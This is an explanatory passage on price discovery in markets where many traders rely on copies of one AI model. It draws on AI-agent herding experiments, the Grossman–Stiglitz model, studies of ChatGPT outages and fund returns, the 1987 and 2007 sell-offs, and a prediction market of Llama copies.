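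In the experiment, traders in nine-round markets exchanged about 1,040 more shares than those in three-round markets, which averaged roughly 1,330, but the final prices were no closer to the truth. If every trader moves the price to their own estimate and learns correctly from the others, trading should stop once each has had a turn. Random sampling may explain some of the extra trades and faulty reasoning others, but the experiment does not separate the two.

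It also doesn't show whether copies do worse than a mixture of models. Galanis measured a team's variety by the spread of its members' scores on a general index of AI capability, which is zero for a team of copies, and did not compare single-model teams directly with mixed ones. In the first wave, a wider spread was associated with smaller errors only among the worst fifth of markets, and had no detectable effect on the average or median error. But the spread measures differences in ability, not in the mistakes that models make, so three different models with equal scores would count as no more varied than three copies.

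In the April results, every medium market reached the right answer, so the single-model teams and the mixed team did equally well. This is a weak test because the third trader always traded last and knew the answer from the start. The experiment also gave all the traders correct facts and probabilities, which left little room for a shared misconception about the world.

### Herding and private signals

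Traders can also rely too much on other people's trades. Suppose the price of the asset in the opening example stays fixed at 50, and traders with 70% accurate signals act one after another. The first two get signals that point to 100, so they buy. The third gets a signal that points to 0. Two signals for 100 and one for 0 still give the asset an expected value of 70, so the third trader buys too, and so does everyone after that, whatever their own signals. Economists call this an information cascade, and later trades in it reveal nothing. They call it herding when traders ignore their own information to follow the majority. If the asset is worth 0, there is a 9% chance that the first two signals both point to 100 and everyone buys.

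A price that responds fully to each trade prevents the cascade. After two purchases, the price is about 84. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70, so they sell, which reveals the bad signal to everyone.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve System economists Hansen and Lee tested whether AI agents herd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. The asset was worth 0 or 100, and private signals were right 70% of the time. Eight traders took turns to trade at a price that a market maker updated by a fixed rule. Before each turn, traders stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, so the researchers could see whether the signal affected their decisions.

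In one version the market maker knew that every trader had a signal, so the price moved quickly and traders always did best by following their own signals. AI agents bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals. In the other version the market maker believed there was only a 15% chance that anything had happened to change the asset's value, so the price moved slowly and herding was sometimes more profitable. In this version the agents followed their signals in 97% of decisions, against 51% for the professionals. The AI agents did not herd in either version.

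The agents avoided herding mostly by ignoring other traders. In one case, four of the six previous traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded before. Given the earlier trades, it was actually worth 96 or 83, so buying was the better choice in both cases. Ignoring other traders also explains why about 9% of decisions in the first version went against the trend regardless of the signal. Once the price has risen above 70, an agent that looks only at its own signal will always want to sell.

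Such an agent would probably sell to A for 60 if it were in B's place. It would lose money on average, but the sale would take place and an observer could learn from it. In a later draft, Hansen and Lee (2026) simulated markets of 100 trades and found that prices approached the true value quickly when all traders followed their own signals. When traders herded whenever that was profitable, prices usually approached the true value faster, but sometimes a few wrong signals started a cascade and the price stayed far from it.

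This benefit may not last, because owners have a reason to train or instruct their copies to pay attention to other trades. When Hansen and Lee used prompts to point out profitable moments to herd, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-moving market. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. Each owner would gain from such instructions, but the public would occasionally see a badly wrong price.

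The results have limited bearing on single-model markets. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave out the effects of many traders using the same model. They ran the experiment separately with four older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro), and their main figures are averages over the four. In the fast-moving market, the share of decisions that followed the signal ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 to 98% for Llama 3. No session mixed the models, so the study doesn't show whether a mixture would have produced better prices.

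The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. In one variation, Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, against the usual association, and the agents traded the wrong way in a quarter of all decisions. That average hides a large difference between models. Claude 3.5 caused the result by getting every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. A market with equal numbers of all four models would have had some traders to counter the error, but in a market of Claude 3.5 copies, every trade moved the price in the opposite direction from the one the signal justified.

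The experiment also drew each trader's signal independently, given the asset's true value. When copies form their own signals by reading documents, those signals may not be independent. Suppose three copies each conclude, with 70% reliability, that the asset will pay 100, and all three buy. A market maker who treats their conclusions as independent evidence raises the price to 93. If all three had drawn their conclusion from the same report, the evidence would support a price of only 70. The price would then be 23 too high, even though each copy followed its own signal and none herded.

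## Who pays for research when every trader has the same analyst

The private signals so far have come free, either from an experimenter or from an owner who happened to know something, but most useful information costs money. Traders will visit a mine, buy satellite pictures of a harbour or read a thousand pages of accounts only if they expect trading on the result to earn more than the research costs. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this need for profit limits how much a price can reveal. If the price revealed everything that paying traders had found out, other traders could learn it from the price for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to pay for research, so there would be no findings for the price to reveal.

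### Enough error to pay for research

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. All traders start out alike, and each chooses whether to pay a cost c for a signal about the risky asset's value. Those who don't pay see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to values. The supply of the asset also varies at random, which has the same effect as noise traders. When the price is high, traders without the signal can't tell whether others have good news or supply is low. The informed traders therefore tend to buy when the asset is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive, and their profit pays for the signal.

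The more traders buy the signal, the less it is worth. Their orders move the price more, so it gives away more of what they know, and there are fewer uninformed traders left to profit from. Traders keep switching until paying and not paying are equally attractive, which happens when

e^(ac) × √(Var(value | signal) / Var(value | price)) = 1.

Here Var(value | signal) is the variance in the asset's value that remains for someone who knows the signal, and Var(value | price) is what remains for someone who sees only the price. The constant e is about 2.718, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. At a = 0.001 per dollar, a trader would pay about $5 to avoid a coin toss for $100. If the left-hand side is above 1, the signal costs more than it is worth.

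Suppose the signal costs $50 and a is 0.001. The price then has to leave about 10.5% more variance than the signal does. If it left less, some buyers would stop paying and the price would get worse, and if it left more, new buyers would come in. Solving the condition for c gives the most that a trader will pay:

c = (1/2a) × ln(Var(value | price) / Var(value | signal)).

In this model, adding noise leaves the price as informative as before, as long as some traders pay for the signal and others don't. The noise makes research more profitable, so just enough extra traders buy the signal to offset it. But with no noise and a cheap enough signal, the market has no equilibrium. If anyone buys the signal, others can infer it from the price for free, so the buyers have wasted their money. But if everyone stops buying, the price no longer reflects the signal, and it becomes worth buying again.

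There is also little trade when the signal is so cheap that everyone has it. Grossman and Stiglitz expected markets with very informative prices to be thin, because their traders hold nearly the same beliefs. Copies that read the same documents would too, and the no-trade theorem is a further reason for them not to trade with one another.

The need for noise traders depends partly on what we assume about traders' appetite for risk. Grossman and Stiglitz assumed that it does not change with wealth. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) instead assumes that traders take bigger risks as they get richer, and finds that prices then stay partly uninformative, and information keeps some value, even without noise traders.

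### A signal that everyone shares

In the 1980 model, everyone who pays gets the same signal. This assumption is odd for human analysts, but it fits a market in which every trader subscribes to one AI model and gives it the same documents. Grossman and Stiglitz noted that their results also hold if the signal measures the asset's value with some error.

Suppose the value has a variance of 1 before any research, and the model's error has a variance of 0.5. For normally distributed quantities, the inverses of the variances add up, so the signal raises their sum from 1 to 1 + 2 = 3 and leaves a variance of 1/3. Because a price cannot reveal more than the traders know, the variance left after seeing the price cannot fall below 1/3, however many traders buy this signal. If 100 traders each had a signal with an independent error of the same size, the sum would be 1 + 100 × 2 = 201, and the variance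 could fall to about 0.005. For an asset whose value typically differs from the first estimate by $10, the best possible price is typically off by $5.77 when traders share one signal and by 71 cents when they have 100 independent ones.

At $50 per signal, the price leaves a variance of 0.368. Cheaper analysis would bring that closer to the limit of 1/3, but getting below 1/3 requires a better model or other evidence. A model with an error variance of 0.05 gives the market as much information as ten independent analysts with error variances of 0.5, even if every trader uses that model.

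### What a second opinion is worth

The formula for c also gives the value of more research to a single small trader, if the numerator is the variance before the trader adds that research to what is already known and the denominator is the variance afterward. The table uses a = 0.001.

| What traders already know | What one trader could add | Variance before | Variance after | Most the trader would pay |
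|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The shared model's analysis | 1 | 0.333 | $549 |
| The shared model's analysis | The same analysis from another copy | 0.333 | 0.333 | $0 |
| The shared model's analysis | An equally accurate signal with independent errors | 0.333 | 0.200 | $255 |
| The shared model's analysis | A different model whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the shared model's | 0.333 | 0.298 | $56 |
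| 100 independent analyses | One more independent analysis | 0.00498 | 0.00493 | $5 |

An independent analyst is worth about fifty times as much in a market of copies as in a market that already pools a hundred independent opinions. So a trader with a different model earns more as the rest converge on one, provided that model makes different mistakes. If its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the shared model's, most of the benefit disappears. The trader would have earned even more when nobody else had any analysis, so the arrival of a shared model can reduce the reward for independent research, even though the reward rises when traders with independent opinions switch to the shared model.

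### Reading the record and adding to it

The independent signal in the table could come from another model or from a new fact, such as a count of lorries leaving the smelter. A shared model makes it cheap to analyse existing records, but somebody still has to count the lorries. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) examined how better analysis of public records affects the use of new facts.

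A trader's response to a private clue depends on β/(γv), where β is how far the clue moves the trader's forecast, v is the variance that remains afterwards, and γ, like a above, measures dislike of risk. Suppose an asset's payoff is the sum of demand, which research can reveal, and luck, which it can't, each with a variance of 1. A trader has a clue about demand with an error variance of 0.5. If the trader hasn't analysed the public record, β is 0.67 and v is 1.33, so β/v is 0.50. If an AI model has already halved the variance of demand by reading the record, β falls to 0.50 and v to 1.25, so β/v is 0.40. The trader now knows more but trades a fifth less on the clue, so noise hides more of the clue from everyone else.

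In Shimao's calculations, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI entered the market, and to 2.07 once investors had retrained their algorithms on the new prices. In one example, much of the extra loss came from investors who had not upgraded but had retrained on prices that others had changed. These losses occurred even though the traders fit their forecasts correctly, and a shared error would add to them.

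People who can't do the analysis themselves gain when advanced AI spreads through a market. In a simulation, the price became about 36% more informative for an observer with limited computing power, but the information it added for an observer with the best analysis fell by about 13%. A newspaper that quotes the price might be better off, while a specialist fund might be worse off. The benefit of upgrading also fell, by 44% in an experiment with neural networks as traders.

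Shimao also gave two language models the same financial data on 50 company-quarters and a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings surprise. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than the older GPT-5.2 did. The difference is small, and giving the estimate less weight makes sense only if the newer model analyzes the data better.

Cheap analysis does not always discourage discovery. *Information Diversity and Complementarities in Trading and Information Acquisition* (Goldstein and Yang, 2015) extends the Grossman–Stiglitz model to a firm whose value has two independent parts, such as its technology and the demand for its products. When more traders know about the technology, the price reveals more about it, so a trader who knows only about demand faces less risk and can trade more aggressively. But if that trader has good news about demand and the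 price is no higher than usual, the technology is probably disappointing, and the trader buys less. When the first effect is strong enough, research on one part makes research on the other more profitable.

A shared model that reads every patent filing might make a customer survey more worth paying for. Shimao's traders cut back because the public record and the private clue were about the same thing.

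Goldstein and Yang also found that, with the number of informed traders fixed, prices reveal more when the traders are evenly divided between the two kinds of information. Suppose the two parts of the firm's value and the noise orders each have a variance of 1. If the informed traders all know about technology and together buy four extra shares for each unit of good news, their formula gives a variance of 1.06 out of 2 remaining once the price is known. If half of them know about demand instead, and each group buys two extra shares per unit, the remaining variance is 0.22. Copies of one model could make up both groups if some owners supplied engineers' reports and others supplied sales figures. But because the traders in this theory observe their part of the value without error, the result supports using varied evidence and doesn't show how much a market gains from varied ways of interpreting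 it.

### Buyers of new facts

Some facts cost nothing extra to learn. The smelter's manager finds out about the cracked furnace by running the smelter, and the firm's copy can act on it whether or not research is profitable. When somebody has to go looking for a fact, the trader's size matters, because the most a trader will pay in the formula is proportional to 1/a. A private investor with a = 0.001 would pay $255 for the independent signal, which is less than the cost of a trip to the mine. A fund that tolerates a thousand times as much risk would pay $255,000 for the same signal. If copies of one model serve millions of small accounts, those accounts could do most of the trading but hardly any of the research.

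The model's developer could also pay for research and spread the cost over all its subscribers. Each subscriber would have a reason to contribute, because otherwise they would be trading without information that everyone else has. But all subscribers would be buying the same signal, and any mistake in it would raise the minimum variance of the price. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on designing markets for AI traders, recommends paying for evidence rather than text. That is sensible given the figures above, because another copy's essay on the same documents is worth nothing to someone who has already read one.

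### Returns as adoption spreads

If a shared analyst's reading of the news ends up in the price, the profit from trading on that reading should shrink as more people use it. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, used GPT-4 to classify headlines about 4,123 American companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. Between October 2021 and May 2024, buying the shares with good news and selling those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe asset by its volatility, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021. It fell to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

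Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that the use of language models made prices more efficient, but the dates only partly support them. The biggest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, so its users cannot have caused most of that drop. The later decline fits their explanation better. Because the headlines were public, the strategy's performance measures the reward for reading news, not the reward for finding new information.

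In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated each fund's reliance on generative AI by measuring how much ChatGPT's reading of company conference calls helped explain its trading, beyond the usual financial data. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies used generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% did in 2024. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of reliance was associated with an extra 2 to 4% a year in risk-adjusted returns. Small or young hedge funds and other kinds of investment companies saw no significant gain from adopting it. Funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out gained much more.

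Everybody could use ChatGPT, so access alone can't explain the difference. The gains went to funds that could combine it with people and data that others lacked, as the Grossman–Stiglitz model would predict. But a comparison between funds can't show how much of the gains would remain if all of them used ChatGPT equally well. The measure also counts a fund as a user if its trades resemble ChatGPT's conclusions, even if the fund reached them another way. However, the results of a survey of fund managers broadly matched the estimates.

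An advantage can fade even if traders don't converge. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied hedge funds that use AI, including older kinds of machine learning, to predict prices. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat others by about 0.5% a month before 2017 but had no detectable advantage afterwards. Yet the average correlation between two AI funds' returns was only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy. This is evidence against the fear that AI makes funds trade alike, but it is fragile, because the August 2025 version of the paper reported the opposite. It also comes from specialist funds, which together managed about $12 billion in 2024 and have an incentive to be different, rather than from customers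 who all pick the same chatbot.

### When the shared analyst goes offline

A ChatGPT outage takes the same analyst away from all its users at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used outages to study how ChatGPT affects trading. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research. It fell more for companies that had just released news, so investors were apparently using ChatGPT to read public announcements. Individual trades also moved prices less during the outages, which suggests that some informed traders had stayed away. Over longer periods, AI-assisted trading made prices more informative.

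*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that ChatGPT was not mainly spreading a common error. But the paper's theory predicts that adoption first makes prices more accurate, as orders become better informed, and then less accurate, as traders' errors become more correlated. In the data, the improvement in price accuracy for the companies most exposed to ChatGPT peaked about ten and a half months after its launch. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because ChatGPT and the rest of the market also changed over those months.

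The harm from a shared error may depend on which traders make it. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that small investors traded 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages and argues that ChatGPT turns their separate mistakes, which would largely cancel out, into a common one. The total of a thousand identical orders has a million times the variance of one order, compared with a thousand times if the orders are unrelated. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, this extra noise makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it until the price is as informative as before. But if those traders use the same AI model as the small investors, their research contains the same mistake, and there is no independent signal to correct the price.

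### The algorithmic market hypothesis

*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, develops the paradox differently. With AI, searching for patterns costs almost nothing, but checking whether a pattern is real is expensive. Someone who tests 10,000 worthless signals at the usual 5% threshold will find about 500 that appear to work. If many traders find the same false pattern, their orders move prices and can make it look true for a while. Simonian concludes that prices "reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information".

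In a single-model market this is close to the limit of 1/3 worked out above, since a price can't be better than the one interpretation behind it. In a mixed market the hypothesis is harder to test, because Simonian's only way to identify the dominant interpretation is to look at prices. He also considers a market inefficient when a model that reads text and one that reads price charts value a share differently by more than the cost of trading, but a price between the two valuations could still be right.

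A hundred firms that search the same data with copies of one model will tend to find the same false patterns, and another copy asked to check the result may repeat the mistake. Checking also takes time, and Simonian points out that the developer may replace the model before enough new data has come in to test its signals.

His broader claim, that cheap analysis could make markets less efficient, has weaker support. It rests on hypothetical simulations that assume fragility grows in proportion to how similar the algorithms are, which is the point in dispute. Cheng et al. and Sheng et al. both found that AI use made prices more informative or efficient, although neither studied a market in which one model did most of the trading.

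Simonian does note that traders lose profit by resembling their competitors, which gives them a reason to pay for unusual data or for a model trained to disagree with the consensus. The table shows the same incentive, with $0 for another copy and $255 for an independent signal. But he expects the cost of being different to fall unevenly and separate traders into layers. Large funds would pay for their own models and evidence, while small investors would stay with the common model.

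## Portfolio insurance in 1987 and quantitative funds in August 2007

Traders who share an analyst tend to share opinions. If they also share a rule about when to sell, they may all sell at once, whatever their opinions. Rival firms sold at the same time in October 1987 and again in August 2007. None used anything like a language model, but many followed nearly the same rule or held nearly the same shares.

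### Selling because prices have fallen

Portfolio insurance let a pension fund own shares while limiting how much it could lose. The fund set a floor for the value of its portfolio, and a computer model calculated how much of the portfolio should be in shares at each level of the market. The fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose.

Suppose a fund with $100 million follows a simplified version of portfolio insurance. It sets a floor of $80 million and keeps three times the amount above the floor in shares, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. The fund is now $14 million above the floor and may hold only $42 million in shares, so it has to sell $12 million, or 22% of its remaining shares. Another 10% fall requires it to sell $8.4 million more. The rule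 requires these sales regardless of why prices fell.

The formulas that firms used in 1987 came from the mathematics of options but had a similar effect. A typical one required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), whose report on the crash is usually called the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady.

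The strategy works only if the fund can find buyers when it needs to sell. If prices dropped 40% before the fund in the example could sell, it would have $76 million left, which is below its floor. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) listed low trading costs and continuous prices as preconditions of every such programme, and wrote that the crash had undermined both. He was a partner in Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, the firm that pioneered the strategy.

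A single fund could count on those conditions, but by October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60 to $90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. Pension funds that adopted it typically bought more shares because they expected to be able to get out quickly, which the Task Force called an "illusion of liquidity". In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the crash as their main example of how trading on a model can change a market until the model's assumptions no longer hold.

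### October 1987

Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after disappointing trade figures and a proposal in Congress to remove tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close the Dow Jones index had lost about 10%. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend an adviser told one client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers were behind on their sales, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

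On Monday the Dow fell 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. The insurers mainly sold index futures, contracts whose price follows a basket of shares. They sold $4 billion worth, over 40% of the day's futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. When their selling pushed futures below the price of the shares, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, which passed the fall on to the New York Stock Exchange. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Even so, the Task Force found that the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required.

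On Tuesday, a halt in futures trading provided a rough test of the insurers' effect on prices. The futures exchange in Chicago suspended trading at about 12:15, which cut most of the insurers off from the market, and the Dow gained 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the insurers' absence may explain only part of the rally, because during the halt other investors could not see the alarmingly low futures prices or buy futures as a cheaper alternative to shares.

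### What other traders made of the selling

About 3% of American shares changed hands during the crash, while the total value of the market fell by about $1 trillion. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) tried to explain how so little selling could cause such a large fall. Leland was another partner in the firm that had sold portfolio insurance, so he had a stake in the answer.

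In their model, traders use prices as evidence of what others know. Brunnermeier and Pedersen attribute the trouble to unequal information about how much the portfolio insurers trade. A trader who underestimates that trading will mistake mechanical selling for a reaction to bad news.

Suppose a share falls from $100 to $90. If selling by informed traders caused the fall, the share is worth $90, but if selling by portfolio insurers caused it, the share is still worth $100. A trader who thinks the two equally likely values the share at $95 and has good reason to buy. A trader who sees only a 10% chance that insurers were responsible values it at $91 and is unlikely to take the risk for an expected gain of $1. With few buyers, the price drops further. The insurers' formulas then require more sales, and the new fall looks like worse news to other traders. Gennotte and Leland found that crashes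 could occur this way even when few traders hedge.

Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, place the mistake before the crash. In their model, traders misread the insurers' purchases during the boom as a sign of good news, and prices fell once the extent of portfolio insurance became clear. If they are right, the crash corrected prices that had been too high, whereas misreading the insurers' sales would have pushed prices too low. The Dow fell from above 2,500 on the Wednesday morning before the crash to 1,738 at Monday's close, and later settled between 1,900 and 2,000. Prices recovered some of their losses but far from all, which is consistent with traders having made both mistakes.

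The selling may also have been larger than it looked. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the price falls in five crashes with those their theory of price impact predicts from the quantities sold, and the 1987 fall was about as large as predicted. Misreading may therefore not be needed to explain the size of the fall.

### The case against blaming portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance in the United States cannot easily explain a crash that happened almost everywhere. In *The International Crash of October 1987*, Roll (1988) found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month. The American market had the fifth smallest fall in local currency. Several Asian markets began falling steeply on 19 October before New York opened. Across the 23 countries, computer-directed trading was associated with smaller falls. The best predictor Roll found of a country's fall was how strongly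 its market had responded to world market movements before the crash.

The Task Force thought it predictable that other markets would follow New York, because New York was the dominant market. The timing is consistent with this, since New York had already fallen for three days when Asia opened on the Monday. Roll's comparison also can't show how far American prices would have fallen without the insurers, because countries differed in many ways besides computer trading. Still, if the insurers' selling had been the main cause, the United States, where they sold, would probably have fared worse than most countries.

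The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), rejected the idea that portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs had driven prices down in a cascade. It argued that their trades responded to a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth, and at most briefly realigned share and futures prices. Overall, the evidence indicates that portfolio insurance explains the speed and hourly swings of the American crash better than it explains the worldwide fall.

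### Five days in August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 had tried to keep their returns from depending on the overall stock market. A long-short fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. If the whole market falls, the fund loses on the shares it owns but gains on those it has sold short. Quantitative funds use computers to choose hundreds or thousands of such positions.

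To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it borrowed and sold. This lowers the price of the shares it owned and raises the price of the ones it borrowed, so any other fund with the same portfolio loses on both sides, even if the two funds have never dealt with each other.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing American shares and sold short the best. For each dollar of the fund's own capital, the basic version held $1 of shares and sold short another $1. Funds commonly borrowed to hold more. At a leverage of 8:1, the two positions total $8 per dollar of capital, which makes every gain and loss four times as large as in the basic version.

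| Day | Simulated strategy, basic | Simulated strategy, 8:1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday while the market as a whole rose, as one would expect if somebody was closing a large long-short portfolio. Friday's rebound suggests that the selling had little to do with what the companies were worth. A fund at 8:1 leverage that held on through the week lost only 1.72%, adding up the daily returns. But by Thursday evening it had lost about a quarter of its capital, and many managers had already cut their positions, by choice or because lenders' limits forced them to, so they missed much of the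 recovery. Newspapers reported that some of the most consistently successful quantitative funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

Competition had encouraged the borrowing. The basic strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998, before trading costs, but only 0.13% in 2007. A fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to match the return it could have earned with 2:1 in 1998.

The funds could end up with similar portfolios without copying one another. Khandani and Lo point out that the funds searched the same historical data and so found the same patterns, such as that shares that look cheap relative to profits tend to do well. Many also measured risk with software from the same few suppliers.

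### Who sold first

Nobody has publicly established who started the selling. Khandani and Lo guessed that a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies had lost money on mortgages and sold shares because they were easier to sell. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) note that the size of the sales is not public either.

Khandani and Lo (2011) revised their account in a follow-up of the same name, using records of individual transactions. They found signs that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July, a burst of selling on the morning of 1 August, and a longer one from the opening on Monday 6 August until 1 p.m. The simulated strategy had made money that Monday. They also concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew some of their capital starting on 8 August. Part of the later losses may therefore have come from a shortage of buyers as well as from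 sales by funds with the same portfolio.

### A crowded exit in numbers

Suppose five funds each own a million shares in the same company at $100, and selling a million shares lowers the price by $3. Each fund has borrowed a different amount to buy its shares, and its lender makes it sell everything once it has lost 20% of its own capital. Fund A loses money on mortgages and sells its shares to raise cash, so the price falls to $97.

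| Fund | Own capital | Has to sell once the price is down to | Price before and after its sale | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $15 million | $97 | $97 → $94 | $4.5 million |
| C | $25 million | $95 | $94 → $91 | $7.5 million |
| D | $35 million | $93 | $91 → $88 | $10.5 million |
| E | $45 million | $91 | $88 → $85 | $13.5 million |

Fund A's sale lowers the share price by 3%, and the forced sales that follow bring the total fall to 15%, without any news about the company. The limits are supposed to stop each fund's loss at 20% of its capital, but all four funds lose 30% because each has to sell while the price is still falling. If buyers later realize what happened and the price returns to $100, the funds don't recover their losses, because they no longer own the shares.

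If fund B had twice as much capital of its own, and so borrowed less, it would not have to sell until the price reached $94, and fund A's sale would force nobody else out. This protection disappears if lenders become nervous. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe a "margin spiral", in which lenders demand more collateral as assets become harder to sell. If lenders responded to fund A's sale by cutting the limit from 20% to 10%, fund B would have to sell at $97 again, and the rest would follow as in the table.

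### Other crowded trades

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a heavily indebted hedge fund, collapsed in much this way in 1998. It bet that differences between the prices of similar bonds would narrow, and its success had attracted imitators. When Russia defaulted on government bonds that August, investors rushed into the safest assets and the differences widened. LTCM lost money, as did other hedge funds and bank trading desks with similar positions. Lenders demanded more collateral, forcing sales that widened the differences further. Khandani and Lo found that their share strategy was largely unharmed in August 1998, possibly because fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares, so losses in one market forced fewer sales in the other.

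In October 2026, hedge funds lost money together as the shares of AI-related companies fell. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), a trade-press report, cites Goldman Sachs figures for human stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds. By mid-October, there had been three days in 2026 on which each of the three groups lost more than 0.8%. There were no such days between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. In one week in November, hedge funds lost more than 3%, their worst weekly loss since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

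These figures show that different kinds of funds owned the same shares, or at least shares that fell together, but not that one fund's sales forced the next to sell. A change of opinion about AI companies would also have hurt all their owners on the same day. But Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that sharp price swings were triggering further selling by systematic funds.

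### What copies of a model would reproduce

Portfolio insurers in 1987 shared a rule for responding to prices. Quantitative funds in August 2007 shared positions, and many also faced similar risk limits from their lenders. Copies of one model would reproduce some of these similarities more readily than others.

A shared rule is the most likely way that copies of one model could cause a similar sell-off. If thousands of owners ask copies what to do after a 10% fall, and describe similar circumstances, most will get similar advice. The sellers of portfolio insurance knew that they were selling a rule, but owners of copies might follow one that nobody had written down and that became apparent only when prices fell.

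Unlike the formulas of 1987, a copy of an AI model can consider why a price fell. If the model recognises forced selling, many copies will buy at the same time and stop the fall. If it mistakes forced selling for a reaction to news, nearly all the potential buyers will make the same mistake. Hansen and Lee's agents would have been hard to mislead in the way that Gennotte and Leland describe, because they mostly ignored other people's trades. Agents that learned more from prices would be easier to mislead.

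Copies are less certain to hold the same positions. Those that build portfolios from the same public information under similar instructions will probably choose many of the same shares, as the quantitative funds did. But their owners have different holdings, tax bills and private information. The results of Chen, Sialm and Xu are mixed and do not show that hedge funds using AI have converged.

Risk limits come mainly from lenders, clients and regulators, so they would be just as similar if every trader used a different model. A common model matters when owners let it choose the limit, because millions of copies might choose to sell at the same round number, such as a 10% loss. Different limits would help even if every fund held the same shares. In the example, if fund C could have waited until $93, the fall would have stopped at $94.

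Traders who have to sell can also try to show that they aren't selling because of bad news. Khandani and Lo mention "sunshine" trades, in which a seller announces a large sale in advance so that others don't mistake it for a sign of private information. A copy could easily do this for an owner who needs cash. But other traders would also know from the announcement when to sell first, as some did in 1987 once they had worked out what the insurers still had to sell.

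## Ten copies in a prediction market

The funds of 1987 and 2007 shared a selling rule or a portfolio. In the markets that Begin and colleagues built, the traders shared an entire model and received the same instructions and evidence, so little except chance distinguished them.

### Fifty questions and a price

The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and each had one true answer and one false one. Each trial had 50 questions. For each question, the copies took turns trading in random order for three rounds under the logarithmic scoring rule. Each copy received a prompt with the current prices and instructions to find the truth, bet on it and state its confidence.

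Software then placed the bet. Every trader started with $100, and if its confidence exceeded the price of its chosen answer, it spent a share of its wealth equal to the gap. The copies usually claimed to be 90 to 100% sure. When both answers cost 50 cents, a copy that is 95% sure spends $45 and raises its answer's price to 68 cents. If the next copy agrees, the price rises to 76 cents, and if it disagrees just as confidently, the price drops to 36. Winnings carried over from one question to the next, so accurate traders gained influence and the market worked much like a vote with unequal weights.
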